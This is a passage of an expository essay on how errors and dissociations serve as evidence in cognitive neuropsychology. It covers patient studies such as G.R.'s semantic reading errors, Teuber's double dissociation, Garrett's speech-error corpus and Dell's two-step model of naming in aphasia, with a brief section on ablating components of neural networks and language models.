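# Errors and dissociations as evidence about mechanism in cognitive neuropsychology

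## What errors and brain damage are taken to show

Cognitive neuropsychology is the study of people with impaired mental abilities to learn how the healthy mind works. Most are adults who have had a stroke or a head wound, though some have been impaired since childhood. The field belongs more to psychology than to neurology. A researcher who examines a patient with a reading disorder wants to know what steps reading involves, and may not be interested in where in the brain they occur. The evidence consists of errors, such as wrong words or wrong sums, and of abilities that are lost while others remain. Psychologists reason in much the same way about healthy speakers' slips and about visual illusions, and researchers now apply the method to artificial neural networks, which they can damage on purpose.

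A well-known error comes from G.R., a patient with a severe missile wound to the left side of the brain, whose reading John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described in 1966. When he read single words aloud, he often produced a different word with a related meaning. He read "daughter" as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". The philosopher Martin Davies sets out the inference in *Double Dissociation* (2010). "Hangman" shares no speech sounds with "guilty", so G.R. had not sounded out the letters. But the words are close in meaning, so the print must have given him some access to the meaning of "guilty". A psychologist would conclude that readers have a path from print to meaning that does not run through sound. The leading theories of the time had no such path. In those theories, a reader first converts print to sound and then understands the sound as if it were speech. When Newcombe told Marshall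 that an ex-serviceman had read "canary" as "parrot", he replied that this was "impossible" and that she must be mistaken.

The oldest contrast between patients comes from Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke, who studied aphasia, a language impairment that follows brain damage, most often a stroke, in the second half of the nineteenth century. In *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology*, Silveri (2025) reports that they linked damage towards the back of the lower left frontal lobe to trouble producing language, and damage towards the back of the left temporal lobe to trouble understanding it. If patients of the first kind still understand language and patients of the second kind still speak, a psychologist would infer that speaking and understanding depend on at least partly different machinery, since damage to a single language faculty would impair both.

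G.R.'s error is informative because the relation between the wrong word and the right one indicates what information he still had. With Broca's and Wernicke's patients, the evidence is what each group can still do.

### Cognitive architecture and modules

Both conclusions concern cognitive architecture, the set of processing components behind an ability and the way information passes between them. Psychologists usually draw an architecture as boxes connected by arrows. In a diagram of reading, one box might stand for the store of familiar written words, another for their meanings and another for their pronunciations. G.R.'s errors are evidence for an arrow directly from the written word to its meaning. The boxes stand for functions, and the diagram need not assign them to places in the brain.

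A module, in the broad sense, is a component that works largely independently of the others. Davies compares modules to the parts of modular furniture or a stereo system, which contribute somewhat independently to the whole. If the turntable breaks, the radio still plays. Caramazza and Coltheart, in *Cognitive Neuropsychology twenty years on* (2006), say that the study of patients depends on this relative independence, without which local brain damage could not remove one function and leave another.

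The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the word more strictly in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine features by which he identified a module:

- it handles a restricted range of subject matter
- it runs automatically whenever the right stimulus appears
- its intermediate steps do not reach consciousness
- it is fast, typically finishing within half a second
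- it is informationally encapsulated, meaning that it works only from its input and from whatever information it stores itself
- its outputs are relatively simple and general
- it has a fixed neural basis
- it breaks down in characteristic ways
- it develops on a characteristic schedule.

A system needs most of these features to an appreciable degree, and encapsulation matters more than the rest. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to a viewer who has just measured them, so the viewer's knowledge has not reached whatever part of vision determines how long they look.

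Selective breakdown is therefore only one item on Fodor's list. A patient who can no longer recognise faces but is otherwise well gives us a reason to think that face recognition has its own machinery, but doesn't show whether that machinery is encapsulated, innate or fast. Fodor also confined his modules to perception and language, and held that reasoning and belief formation have no such structure. Cognitive neuropsychologists disagree about how much of this to accept. Caramazza and Coltheart report that Coltheart is committed to modules in Fodor's sense, while Caramazza assumes only that the mind has components. They add that research on disorders of belief has made good progress, where Fodor expected none. Most arguments from patients require only the assumption that the mind has components.

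### Associations and dissociations

When a patient loses two abilities together, the two impairments form an association. An association does not prove that both abilities use the same component, because brain anatomy can produce one by accident. *Discovery Problem and Cognitive Neuropsychology*, an undated essay on the field's methods, recounts a standard example from the psychologist Tim Shallice's 1988 book. Patients with Gerstmann syndrome had trouble with calculation, telling left from right and other tasks that seemed to have little in common. Psychologists speculated about a function that might link them. It then emerged that each symptom could occur without the others, and that the brain areas behind the tasks lay close together, so one injury tended to damage them all.

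A dissociation is impaired performance on one task with spared, or much better, performance on another. It is a single dissociation if only one direction has been observed. In a double dissociation, performance is impaired on task I and spared on task II in one patient or after one lesion (area of damage), and the reverse is true for another. The supposed contrast between Broca's and Wernicke's patients has this form.

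The same pattern appears on a much finer scale. Caramazza and Coltheart trace how researchers' account of Broca's aphasia changed. People with the condition often speak and understand with little grammar, and in 1976 Caramazza and Edgar Zurif proposed that the cause was damage to a single system that handles sentence structure in both speaking and understanding. Researchers then found patients whose grammar failed in speaking but not in understanding, and others with the opposite pattern, so damage to one system could not account for every case. The problems in speech also differed between patients. Some have trouble with function words, the small words such as "the" and "of" that hold a sentence together, but can manage affixes, the endings such as "-ed" and "-s", while others show the reverse. In each case, psychologists ask which architectures could break in both ways.

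### Teuber's definition of 1955

The term comes from Hans-Lukas Teuber (1916–1977), a German-born psychologist who later founded the psychology department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Hans-Lukas Teuber* (Hurvich, Jameson and Rosenblith, 1987) traces his work on the subject to 1945, when he began testing men with fresh battle injuries in an improvised laboratory at the San Diego Naval Hospital. He and his colleagues treated the wounds as experiments of nature. From 1947, in New York, he recruited veterans with penetrating head wounds, whatever their complaints, and compared them with veterans whose wounds had damaged nerves outside the brain. Such control groups were not yet standard in testing neurological patients. In all, he worked with 520 brain-injured people.

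His 1955 paper started from the finding that damage to both temporal lobes impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. Davies separates two questions that this finding raises. The first is whether visual discrimination depends on the temporal lobes alone or on other areas as well. The second is whether the temporal lobes serve only vision or do something more general. An obvious way to approach the second question is to test another sense. If people with temporal damage can still tell objects apart by touch, the temporal lobes would seem to serve vision specifically.

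Teuber thought this evidence too weak, because the temporal lobes might serve both senses and visual discrimination might simply be easier to disrupt. Moderate damage would then impair it first. He called this possibility a "hierarchy of function", and Karl Lashley's experiments gave him reason to take it seriously. Lashley had removed parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, from rats. He reported in 1930 that losing more than about 15 per cent of the cortex, from any part of it, seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze, while the ability to run a simpler maze survived losses of as much as 50 per cent. A rat missing 30 per cent of its cortex would therefore fail in the complex maze and succeed in the simple one. That is a dissociation, yet on Lashley's account both habits depend on the same tissue and differ only in how much of it they need.

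Teuber's remedy was to look for a second case with the opposite pattern and with damage somewhere else. In his example, task I is tactile discrimination and task II is visual discrimination:

| | Task I: tactile discrimination | Task II: visual discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, damage to the temporal lobes | normal | impaired |
| Patient B, damage at another site | impaired | normal |

Davies reconstructs the argument from this table. Patient A fails the visual task, which suggests that visual discrimination depends on an area that includes the site of A's lesion. Patient B passes it, so that area does not extend as far as the site of B's lesion. B also fails the tactile task, which counts against the idea that A could still do it only because tactile discrimination is less easily damaged than visual discrimination. A single dissociation could not provide this evidence. Visual discrimination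 therefore probably depends on an area around A's lesion that plays no part in tactile discrimination. The same argument with the tasks exchanged suggests that tactile discrimination depends on an area around B's lesion that plays no part in visual discrimination.

Even then, the conclusion covers only the two abilities tested. Teuber had no evidence on whether the temporal lobes also help people tell sounds apart, so he could not say that they served only vision. He did describe double dissociation as "what is needed for conclusive proof" of a specific function, but later writers have considerably weakened that claim.

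Teuber's definition requires the two patients to have lesions in different places because his question was about location. Hurvich and colleagues present the principle as a check on claims that a particular lesion causes a particular deficit. The lesion should produce that deficit and not another, while a lesion elsewhere should produce the other deficit and not the first. Cognitive neuropsychologists kept the two opposite patterns of performance but dropped the condition about lesion sites. Max Coltheart, quoted by Davies, writes that "cognitive neuropsychology is about the mind, while neuropsychology is about the brain". For a claim about the mind's components, it is enough that each of two components can fail without the other, even if they are adjacent or overlap in the brain. Usage still varies, and Silveri includes different lesion sites in her definition.

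### From the diagram-makers to a journal

The method is older than Teuber's term for it. In the second half of the nineteenth century Wernicke, Ludwig Lichtheim, Henry Charlton Bastian and other neurologists inferred the parts of the language system from the ways in which speech and reading broke down. They were called "diagram-makers" because they drew their proposals as boxes and arrows. Caramazza and Coltheart judge that the diagrams were good psychology, since they contain simplified versions of present-day models, but that the attempt to find the boxes in the brain failed. That failure drew severe criticism from neurologists such as Henry Head in 1926. The criticism, together with behaviourism, which had no place for inner mental processes, led the approach to practically disappear for the first half of the twentieth century. It returned with Marshall and Newcombe's work on reading in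 1966 and a study of memory by Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington in 1970. A first conference was held at Oxford in 1979, and the journal *Cognitive Neuropsychology* began publication in 1984. In its first issue Coltheart gave the field two aims, which Davies quotes: to test models of normal cognition by how well they explain the precise performance of people with cognitive disorders, and to use such models to explain what has gone wrong in a particular patient and what still works.

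### Networks and ablation

A diagram of a proposed cognitive system labels its components but doesn't show how each one works. To test whether the system would fail as patients do, researchers can build it as a computer program and damage the program. Caramazza and Coltheart count a match between the "lesioned" program's symptoms and those of patients as further support for a theory.

Many of these programs are connectionist networks, which consist of simple units that pass activation to one another through connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that gives its strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the units as analogues of neurons and the weights as models of the effects of synapses. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of the connection it came through, adds up the results and becomes more or less active accordingly. In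 a network that reads aloud, the input units might code the letters of a word and the output units its sounds, with further units in between. The network usually learns its weights from examples. It starts with random weights, and when it produces a wrong answer, a learning procedure changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many thousands of examples, the answers are mostly right.

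It is often hard to find any one place where such a network stores what it has learned. A designer could reserve one unit for "cat" and another for "dog", but in a distributed representation each item is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many items, so "cat" and "dog" are different patterns over the same units. The brain appears to code some things this way. Neurons in the motor cortex each respond most strongly to one direction of reaching and less strongly to neighbouring directions, and the whole population is needed to specify a movement. Where the coding is distributed, losing one unit tends to make performance slightly worse on many items and seldom removes just one item.

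A language model is a much larger neural network, trained to predict the next piece of text. Current ones are mostly transformers, a design from 2017. The model splits the text into words or parts of words and turns each piece into a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two main parts. The attention part brings information from earlier pieces of text to the current one. In a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", it can carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the point where the verb has to be "are", not "is". Attention usually has several units called heads, which work in parallel and can carry different information. The feed-forward part is a small, ordinary network that processes each position separately, including the information attention has brought there. Both parts add their results to the list, and after the last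 layer the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next piece.

Ablation is the deliberate removal of part of a system to see which abilities it loses. In an artificial neural network, a researcher might set the output of some units or of an attention head to zero, or replace it with its average value, and then repeat the tests that the intact network passed. If the network now gets verb endings wrong but still answers questions about geography, this is a dissociation. The researcher can choose exactly what to remove, put it back, and then remove something else from the same network. They can also look inside the network and compare the components they inferred from the damage with the ones that are there. A stroke offers no such control over what is removed. Silveri points out that the edge of the damage depends on the blood supply and is unlikely to follow the boundary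 of an area with a single function. But artificial networks are at best abstract versions of brain networks, as Silveri also notes, so a mechanism found in one is a candidate explanation for a patient's symptoms and still needs evidence from patients.

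## Slips of the tongue and the levels of sentence planning

Healthy speakers make errors too, and psychologists have used these errors to work out how people plan a sentence. Experiments on the subject are difficult, because a researcher cannot control what a speaker wants to say. Merrill Garrett, in *The Analysis of Sentence Production* (1975), worked from slips of the tongue instead. Over about three and a half years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he and his colleague S. R. Shattuck collected some 3,400 of them, nearly all from spontaneous speech. They wrote down the slips they heard and accepted others from friends, colleagues and students. The main types in this MIT corpus are:

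| Type | Intended | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Word exchange | suicide is a form of murder | murder is a form of suicide |
| Sound exchange | shovels snow | snovels show |
| Stranding | packed two trunks | trunked two packs |
| Shift | gets it done | get its done |
| Substitution | it's too heavy | it's too light |
| Fusion | lecture *or* lesson | lection |

In a stranding error, two word stems change places and leave their endings behind. In a shift, only one element moves.

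Garrett's argument rests mostly on exchanges. A speaker who says "snovels show" for "shovels snow" must have had the sounds of "snow" ready before starting to say "shovels". An exchange is therefore evidence of how much of the sentence the speaker was planning at once, and of which properties of the words mattered at that point.

### Three kinds of exchange

For each exchange, Garrett recorded whether the two words were the same part of speech and how many words stood between them. When two neighbouring words come out in the wrong order, nobody can tell whether they exchanged or one shifted past the other, so he did not count those cases as word exchanges. To keep the comparison fair, the last column below leaves out neighbouring words for all three types.

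| What changes places | Same part of speech | Different part of speech | Two or more words in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 84 | 13 | 48 of 97 |
| Stems, leaving endings behind | 16 | 30 | 4 of 17 |
| Sounds | 23 | 96 | 11 of 67 |

Whole words mostly change places with words of the same part of speech, and about half of these exchanges reach across two or more other words. The process that went wrong must have had access to parts of speech and been handling words from different phrases together. Sound exchanges are more local and mostly ignore part of speech, as with the verb "shovels" and the noun "snow". Consonants exchange only with consonants, and the two sounds tend to come from the same position in their words.

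From these two rows alone, Garrett could have attributed the difference to the size of the units, with one process for words and another for sounds. The stranding errors count against this. "Trunk" and "pack" are complete words, but stem exchanges, like sound exchanges, usually involve words of different parts of speech and seldom span long distances. Garrett therefore needed two processes that handle words, one of which also handles sounds.

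Distance alone might explain the table, however. Neighbouring words in English are often different parts of speech, such as an adjective and its noun, so any process that mixes up close neighbours will tend to involve different parts of speech. Garrett responded by comparing exchanges over the same distance. With exactly one word in between, 37 whole-word exchanges involved words of the same part of speech and 12 did not, while the figures for sound exchanges were 15 and 41. The comparison works less well for stem exchanges, where the figures were 5 and 8. Garrett admitted that his evidence for two levels was slender at this point and looked for more in the other types of slip.

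### The functional and positional levels

Garrett called his two levels functional and positional. At the functional level, the speaker has chosen the main words and given them grammatical roles, such as subject or object, but has not yet put them in order. Word exchanges happen at this level, when the speaker confuses two words with similar roles. At the positional level, the speaker has a frame that fixes the order of the sentence and already contains the grammatical endings and function words. The speaker then inserts the nouns, verbs and adjectives into the frame's empty slots. For "packed two trunks", the frame would be roughly a verb slot with "-ed", then "two", then a noun slot with "-s". If the stems go into each other's slots, the result is "trunked two packs".

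If the endings belong to the frame, they should not exchange with each other, and Garrett found no slip like "the boying shouts" for "the boys shouting". Of the 46 stem exchanges, 33 left behind only grammatical endings, such as those for tense and number. Sounds should also exchange between the inserted words and not involve function words. Only 2 of 137 sound exchanges involved a function word, compared with 20 of 97 word exchanges.

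Shifts, by contrast, mostly move pieces of the frame. All 25 of the word endings that shifted had a grammatical or word-forming role, as in "weird everier" for "weirder every day". More than three-quarters of the whole words that shifted were function words, as in "Who would else like one?" Garrett placed these errors in the step from the functional level to the positional level, where the speaker settles the order.

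Substitutions and fusions belong to the earlier step, from the message to the functional level. The wrong word is usually related in meaning to the right one, often as its opposite, and is nearly always the same part of speech. Exchanged words showed no such relation in meaning, which is one reason Garrett thought exchanges arise while the speaker is building the sentence rather than while choosing what to say.

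### Accommodation and the order of the stages

Speakers adjust the rest of the phrase to fit a slip, which is evidence for which stage comes first. The linguist Victoria Fromkin, in *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances* (1971), had already described such cases from her collection of more than 600 slips. One speaker meant to say "an eating marathon" and said "a meeting arathon". The *m* must have moved before he settled on "a" or "an", because otherwise he would have said "an meeting arathon".

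Fromkin also showed that speakers follow a rule when they change "a" or "an" to fit a slip, rather than just making the phrase easier to pronounce. English speakers have no trouble with the vowel sequence in "America is", so nothing in the sounds themselves requires "an" before a vowel. The speaker must apply the rule after the slip but before sending commands to the muscles. In Fromkin's model, a speaker forms a meaning, builds a sentence structure, assigns the intonation, looks up the words and finally adjusts their forms. Sounds get out of order before the last step.

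Garrett's example is "a money's aunt", from "an aunt's money". The two stems changed places, but the possessive ending stayed where it was. The article became "a", and the ending took the *z* sound that follows "money" instead of the *s* that follows "aunt". The MIT corpus contained about 20 slips that clearly required this kind of adjustment, and the speakers made it every time. Garrett concluded that stems and sounds are exchanged before the stage that determines the details of pronunciation.

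He used the same evidence against a rival explanation, in which stressed syllables have stronger motor commands that cause them to be spoken in the wrong place. A speaker who meant to say "beating your head against a brick wall" said "beating your brick against a head wall", but the stress pattern of the phrase did not change. If a stronger motor command had moved the word, its stress should have moved too.

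Accommodation could be a normal step in planning, or it could result from a check that repairs faulty phrases before the speaker utters them, a possibility Garrett allowed for. Accommodation alone does not show which process makes the adjustment, but in both cases the adjustment follows the slip.

### Testing whether the stages are independent

If the two levels worked independently, the sound of words should not affect how they are chosen and arranged at the functional level, and misordered sounds should not be biased towards forming real words. Garrett thought both predictions held. He found no tendency for exchanged words to sound alike, and he reported that sound errors produced nonwords as often as words.

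Gary Dell and Peter Reich tested these predictions on a collection of slips in *Stages in sentence production* (1981). The results went against independence in three ways. Misordered sounds tended to form real words, the words involved in word errors tended to sound alike, and many substitutions were mixed errors, in which the substituted word resembled the intended one in both meaning and sound. Dell and Reich proposed that information leaks between the stages through the mental lexicon, the speaker's store of words, making some errors more likely than others. The two-step model of word production later specified a mechanism for this leak.

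Counts like these need to be compared with what chance would produce. Many short English words differ by a single sound, so some sound errors will form words by accident, and two words related in meaning will sometimes sound alike. Garrett's even split between words and nonwords is hard to interpret without knowing how often random sound swaps between similar words would produce real words. If they did so only a third of the time, an even split would show a bias towards words. Garrett also acknowledged that his judgements of similarity were rough, since he counted two words as similar in sound only when the overlap was obvious.

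Some slips are also hard to classify. John Alderete, in *Simon Fraser University Speech Error Database* (2025), estimates that roughly 14 per cent of the sound substitutions in his database could equally be word substitutions, because the result is a real word, and that about 6 per cent of the word substitutions could be sound errors. Estimates of how far the levels interact therefore depend on how researchers classify the doubtful cases.

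Brian Butterworth raised a similar doubt on different grounds in *Speech errors* (1981). In both old and modern collections, he found improbably many slips that seemed to require two supposedly independent stages to fail together. If each stage failed independently once in a thousand words, both would fail on the same word only once in a million. He proposed that processes run in parallel and check one another, rather than following a strict sequence.

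### How reliable the collections are

Garrett warned that his collection was far from a random sample. He rarely noticed vowel errors unless two vowels had changed places, and he and his closest colleagues had made a large share of the slips. He therefore gave little weight to how common each type was and relied on sharp contrasts within a type. Fromkin likewise assumed that many errors go unheard.

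In 1975, Bernard Baars, Michael Motley and Donald MacKay published a method for inducing slips in the laboratory. The participant silently reads pairs of words, such as "dog bone", "dust ball" and "dead bug", in which the first word begins with *d* and the second with *b*. The next pair reverses the pattern, and a signal tells the participant to say it aloud. "Barn door" then sometimes comes out as "darn bore". The experimenter knows what the participant intended and can arrange equal opportunities for slips that form words and slips that form nonsense. Baars and his colleagues found that slips forming words were more common, so the bias toward words does not depend on what collectors notice in conversation. They attributed the bias to a check on speech before it is uttered, an explanation that would not require sounds to influence the earlier choice of words. Their method uses isolated word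 pairs, so it cannot test Garrett's functional level.

Writing slips down can also mislead, because the transcriber has to choose a letter or phonetic symbol, which makes every error look like the replacement of one whole sound by another. In 1990, Richard Mowrey and Ian MacKay recorded the activity of speakers' muscles and argued that some errors are too slight to hear. In *The Neurocognitive Mechanisms of Speech Production*, McClain and Goldrick describe a 2006 finding by Goldrick and Sheila Blumstein: when a speaker says "big" for "pig", the *b* has properties between those of a normal *b* and a normal *p*. The intended sound still has an effect while the speaker articulates the wrong one. In *Cascading activation in phonological planning and articulation*, Alderete, Baese-Berk and colleagues (2021) studied the same question using slips from ordinary conversation. This evidence weakens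 the claim that slips move whole sounds intact and suggests that planning and articulation are not fully separate.

Recordings, which listeners can replay, provide the largest check on the old collections. Alderete's English database contains 8,949 slips that trained collectors found in about 360 hours of podcasts. He estimates that speakers make at least one error every 48.5 seconds and that his collectors caught about one in three. Alderete and Davies, in *Investigating Perceptual Biases, Data Reliability, and Data Discovery* (2018), found that different listeners notice different errors in the same recording, although the relative frequencies of the error patterns are similar across listeners.

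Exchanges make up only 0.57 per cent of the slips from recordings, or about 50 slips, whereas unambiguous exchanges make up about 8 per cent of the MIT corpus. People who collect slips by ear evidently notice or remember exchanges far more than other errors. This bias could have affected Garrett's table. Exchanging two nouns leaves a grammatical sentence with an absurd meaning, which is easy to remember, so such exchanges may be over-represented. But "trunked two packs" is just as memorable, and slips like it usually swap words from different parts of speech. Garrett also found the same patterns in exchanges that speakers broke off partway as in completed ones. His contrasts are probably real, though 50 exchanges are too few to repeat the table with recorded speech.

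Alderete and Davies confirmed from the recordings one of his regularities, that the intended word and the word spoken in its place tend to be the same part of speech. Garrett found no slips in his corpus that began a word with a cluster English does not allow, such as *sd*, and Fromkin held that slips never break the sound patterns of the language. That rule has needed revision, because 5.46 per cent of the errors below the level of the word in Alderete's database break those patterns. Collectors working by ear may have missed such errors or heard them as something more familiar.

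Experiments now support the case for separate levels, along with slips. McClain and Goldrick describe a 1986 experiment by Kathryn Bock in which people repeated a sentence and then described an unrelated picture. After repeating "A rock climber sold some cocaine to an undercover agent", they were more likely to say "The woman is showing the dress to the man" than "The woman is showing the man the dress". The structure carried over although the main words and their meanings did not, so speakers must represent it separately. McClain and Goldrick report wide agreement that meaning, grammar and sound have their own levels, and that these levels interact to a limited degree. Researchers still disagree about whether a word's sounds can influence which word a speaker selects, or whether they affect the choice only when speakers check what they are about to say.

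## Naming errors in aphasia and the two-step model of word production

Slips alone cannot easily settle this dispute, because information could leak between stages in several ways, each making slightly different errors likely. Building a computer model requires researchers to specify what information passes, in which direction and when. In 1997, Gary Dell, Myrna Schwartz and three colleagues published such a model, known as the interactive two-step model, which simulates both healthy speakers and people with aphasia. It covers only naming a picture with a single word, so it leaves out the sentence frames of Garrett's positional level. But in a naming test, the researcher knows which word the speaker was trying to say.

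### How the model names a cat

The network has three layers of units, as Dell, Nozari and Oppenheim explain in *Word Production*. Units in the top layer stand for features of meaning, such as being furry or a pet. The middle layer has one unit for each word, and the bottom layer has one for each phoneme, or speech sound. The unit for the word "cat", which psychologists write as CAT, connects up to the features of a cat and down to *k*, *a* and *t*. Every connection carries activation in both directions.

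The same rule updates every unit at each time step:

A(j, t) = (1 − q) × A(j, t − 1) + Σ w(i, j) × A(i, t − 1) + noise

A(j, t) is the activation of unit j at time t. The unit loses a fraction q of its previous activation, where q is the decay rate. It then gains each neighbour i's activation multiplied by the weight w of the connection between them, plus a random amount of noise. If q is 0.5 and every weight is 0.04, a unit with an activation of 1 and three neighbours, each with an activation of 2, moves to 0.5 + 3 × 0.04 × 2 = 0.74 before noise. Because all the weights are positive, units cannot suppress one another, and only decay and noise can lower activation.

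Naming a pictured cat starts with a jolt of activation to the cat's features, and this activation then spreads through the network for a fixed period. CAT receives the most activation, and DOG receives some because dogs and cats share features. Before the model selects a word, CAT also activates its phonemes, which send some activation back to every word that contains them, including MAT and RAT. At the end of the period, the model selects the most active word unit of the right grammatical category, which for a pictured object means a singular noun. Noise sometimes makes a word other than CAT the most active.

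The selected word then receives a second jolt, which is large compared with the activation left over elsewhere. Activation spreads for another fixed period, again in both directions, and the model selects the most active phonemes. Errors can arise at either selection:

| Response to a picture of a cat | Type of error | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| dog | semantic | DOG shares features with CAT and wins the word selection |
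| rat | mixed | RAT shares both features and phonemes with CAT |
| mat | formal (related in sound only) | MAT wins the word selection through its shared phonemes, or *m* replaces *k* at the phoneme selection |
| log | unrelated | noise at the word selection |
| cag | nonword | *g* replaces *t* at the phoneme selection |

A nonword can come only from the phoneme selection, since the word selection always yields a word.

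### Mixed errors and lexical bias

When he was vice president, Joe Biden once referred to the pope as the "president". Both words name the holder of a powerful office and begin with the same sound. In the model, the shared sound makes the error more likely, because PRESIDENT receives activation from the features it shares with POPE and a little more from *p*. A word equally close in meaning that began with another sound would receive only the activation from the features. The model thus explains the mixed-error effect, the excess of mixed errors that Dell and Reich found in slips.

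Feedback also explains the bias of sound errors towards real words, known as lexical bias. If *m*, *a* and *t* become active together while the model is producing "cat", they activate the word unit MAT, which activates them further. "Cag" has no word unit to strengthen its phonemes in this way.

Mixed errors are particularly hard to compare with chance, because a patient who aims for "cat" and gets one phoneme wrong may say "rat" without any influence from its meaning. In *A restricted interaction account (RIA) of spoken word production* (2002), Goldrick and Rapp addressed this for a patient, CSS, by removing every mixed error that could have started as a sound error. The remaining semantic errors still shared 26.9 per cent of their phonemes with the intended words, compared with 12.9 per cent for words paired at random.

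### An editor in place of feedback

The two effects could also come from the check on planned speech that Baars and his colleagues proposed. An internal editor might compare each planned word with the intended one and stop most errors. If it detects nonwords easily, fewer of them will reach the listener, and the remaining errors will tend to be real words. If it misses "rat" in place of "cat" more often than "dog" in place of "cat", more mixed errors will get through.

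Speakers do monitor what they are about to say, and Dell and colleagues accept that monitoring causes at least part of the lexical bias. In experiments, the size of the bias changes with the instructions and materials, which is easier to explain if the check is flexible. But existing theories explain little about how the editor identifies the intended word or when it operates. Goldrick and Rapp add an argument from patients. Healthy people almost never make a mistake when they name simple pictures without time pressure, so an editor that was always active would have to be very good at catching errors in this task. A patient who produces many mixed errors would then need two impairments, one in producing words and another in the editor. A stroke can damage several functions at once, but this explanation requires an extra assumption for every such patient.

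In both explanations, information passes from sounds back to words. In the two-step model this happens while the speaker is selecting the word, and in the editor account it happens afterwards.

### WEAVER++ and the evidence from response times

Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer (1999), in *A theory of lexical access in speech production*, set out the main alternative, a theory in which information flows only forward during planning. Ardi Roelofs had built it as a computer model called WEAVER++. It, too, has a network with spreading activation and decay, but each concept has a single unit, and each connection has a label. The label on the connection from the concept of a cat to CAT marks CAT as the name of that concept. The model selects a word only if the label confirms that it names the intended concept and its activation is sufficiently above that of all the other words. No phoneme becomes active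 until a word is selected. Because of the check on labels, WEAVER++ makes mistakes only if the modeller assumes that the check sometimes fails.

WEAVER++ is designed to predict how long correct naming takes. People name a picture of a cat more slowly while hearing "dog" than while hearing an unrelated word. In the model, hearing "dog" activates DOG, so CAT takes longer to become active enough relative to DOG to be selected. The model also predicts the effect of shared sounds among the answers in a block of trials. People respond faster if every word begins with *b*, and faster still if they all begin like "baby", "bacon" and "basin". Shared endings don't speed responses, which is consistent with speakers assembling a word from its beginning.

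Willem Levelt had argued for this emphasis on correct speech in an earlier exchange with Dell. In *Normal and Deviant Lexical Processing*, Levelt, Schriefers and colleagues (1991) argued that a theory of speaking should be tested against the normal process, not its "infrequent derailments". They compared a theory based only on errors to a theory of vision based only on illusions. They also asked what purpose feedback from sounds to words could serve, since in speaking it would only cause mistakes. The one good reason they could see was that the same network might be used for understanding speech, where information has to travel from sounds to words.

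Their own evidence came from people who were about to name a picture when they heard a word or a nonword and had to decide which it was. With a picture of a sheep, the decision took 88 milliseconds longer for "sheet" than for an unrelated word, which suggests that the sounds of "sheep" were active. It took 106 milliseconds longer for "goat", so that word was active too. But "goal", which sounds like "goat", had no effect. The speakers seemed to have activated the word "goat" without its sounds, whereas in the two-step model activation spreads to the phonemes of every active word.

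Later experiments went against a strict separation. In 1998, Robert Peterson and Pamela Savoy asked people to name pictures and sometimes interrupted them with a printed word to read aloud. People who were about to say "couch" read "soda" faster than an unrelated word, presumably because "sofa" had activated its sounds. Levelt and his colleagues could allow for this case, because their theory lets a speaker select two near-synonyms at once. In *Investigating the flow of information during speaking*, Bölte, Böhl and colleagues (2015) reported an effect that this exception does not cover. They asked German speakers to name a picture of a garden chair (*Gartenstuhl*) and ignore two other pictures. Speakers named the chair faster when the ignored pictures showed objects whose names also begin with *Garten*, such as a garden hose (*Gartenschlauch*) and a garden gnome (*Gartenzwerg*). Most researchers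 now accept that the sounds of unselected words become active to some degree, which psychologists call cascading. Cascading does not require feedback, in which activation returns from sounds to words.

### Ninety-four patients and two parameters

Dell and colleagues answer the objection about derailments by arguing that errors follow the same regularities as correct speech. For example, speakers make more errors on rare words and are slower to name them correctly. If a single model can produce correct speech, ordinary slips and the errors of damaged speakers, the errors are evidence about the normal system. Aphasic errors are the hardest case, because an abnormal system produces them. Sigmund Freud claimed in 1891 that they differ from ordinary slips in degree, not in kind. Schwartz and four colleagues called this the continuity thesis and tested it in 2006.

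They asked 94 people with aphasia to name the same 175 pictures and sorted the answers into correct responses and the five types of error in the table above. Healthy speakers name about 98 per cent of such pictures correctly, and their errors are mostly semantic. The model reproduces this pattern when the weights between features and words (*s*) and between words and phonemes (*p*) are between 0.04 and 0.06. To simulate a patient, the researchers lowered only *s* and *p* until the model's proportions of each response type came as close as possible to the patient's. Across all patients, the fitted models accounted for 94.5 per cent of the variance in these proportions.

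One patient from the same aphasia research programme had a normal or nearly normal *s* of 0.034 but a very low *p* of 0.011:

| | Correct | Semantic | Formal | Mixed | Unrelated | Nonword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 58% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 1% | 35% |
| Model | 55% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 1% | 34% |

This patient mostly selected the right word but often failed to retrieve its phonemes.

A stronger test is whether the values of *s* and *p* from naming can predict performance in a different task. In *A case-series test of the interactive two-step model of lexical access* (2007), Dell, Martin and Schwartz tried this with 65 patients who repeated words they had heard. They assumed that a patient who recognises a spoken word has already selected it and only has to retrieve its phonemes, so they ran the second step of the model with each patient's own weights. The predictions were good for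 most patients and too low for some. For the patient in the table, the model predicted a score of 57 per cent correct, and the actual score was 74 per cent.

Apart from the failed prediction, the model also had no way to repeat a nonword, which has no word unit, although healthy people do this easily. The researchers therefore added a direct route from heard sounds to phonemes. The patient could repeat only 15 per cent of nonwords, and the direct route reproduced this score with a weight of 0.013. With both routes active, the model's score for real words rose to 75 per cent, close to the patient's actual 74 per cent. This score was predicted rather than fitted, because the researchers had set the new weight from the nonwords alone.

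Another possibility was that patients repeat words through the direct route alone. Word frequency does not affect that route, so patients would then have made about as many errors on common words as on rare ones. Nozari and colleagues tested this in 2010 with 59 patients. Word frequency affected nonword errors about as much in repetition as in naming, which suggests that the patients used their knowledge of words when repeating them.

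### How much a good fit proves

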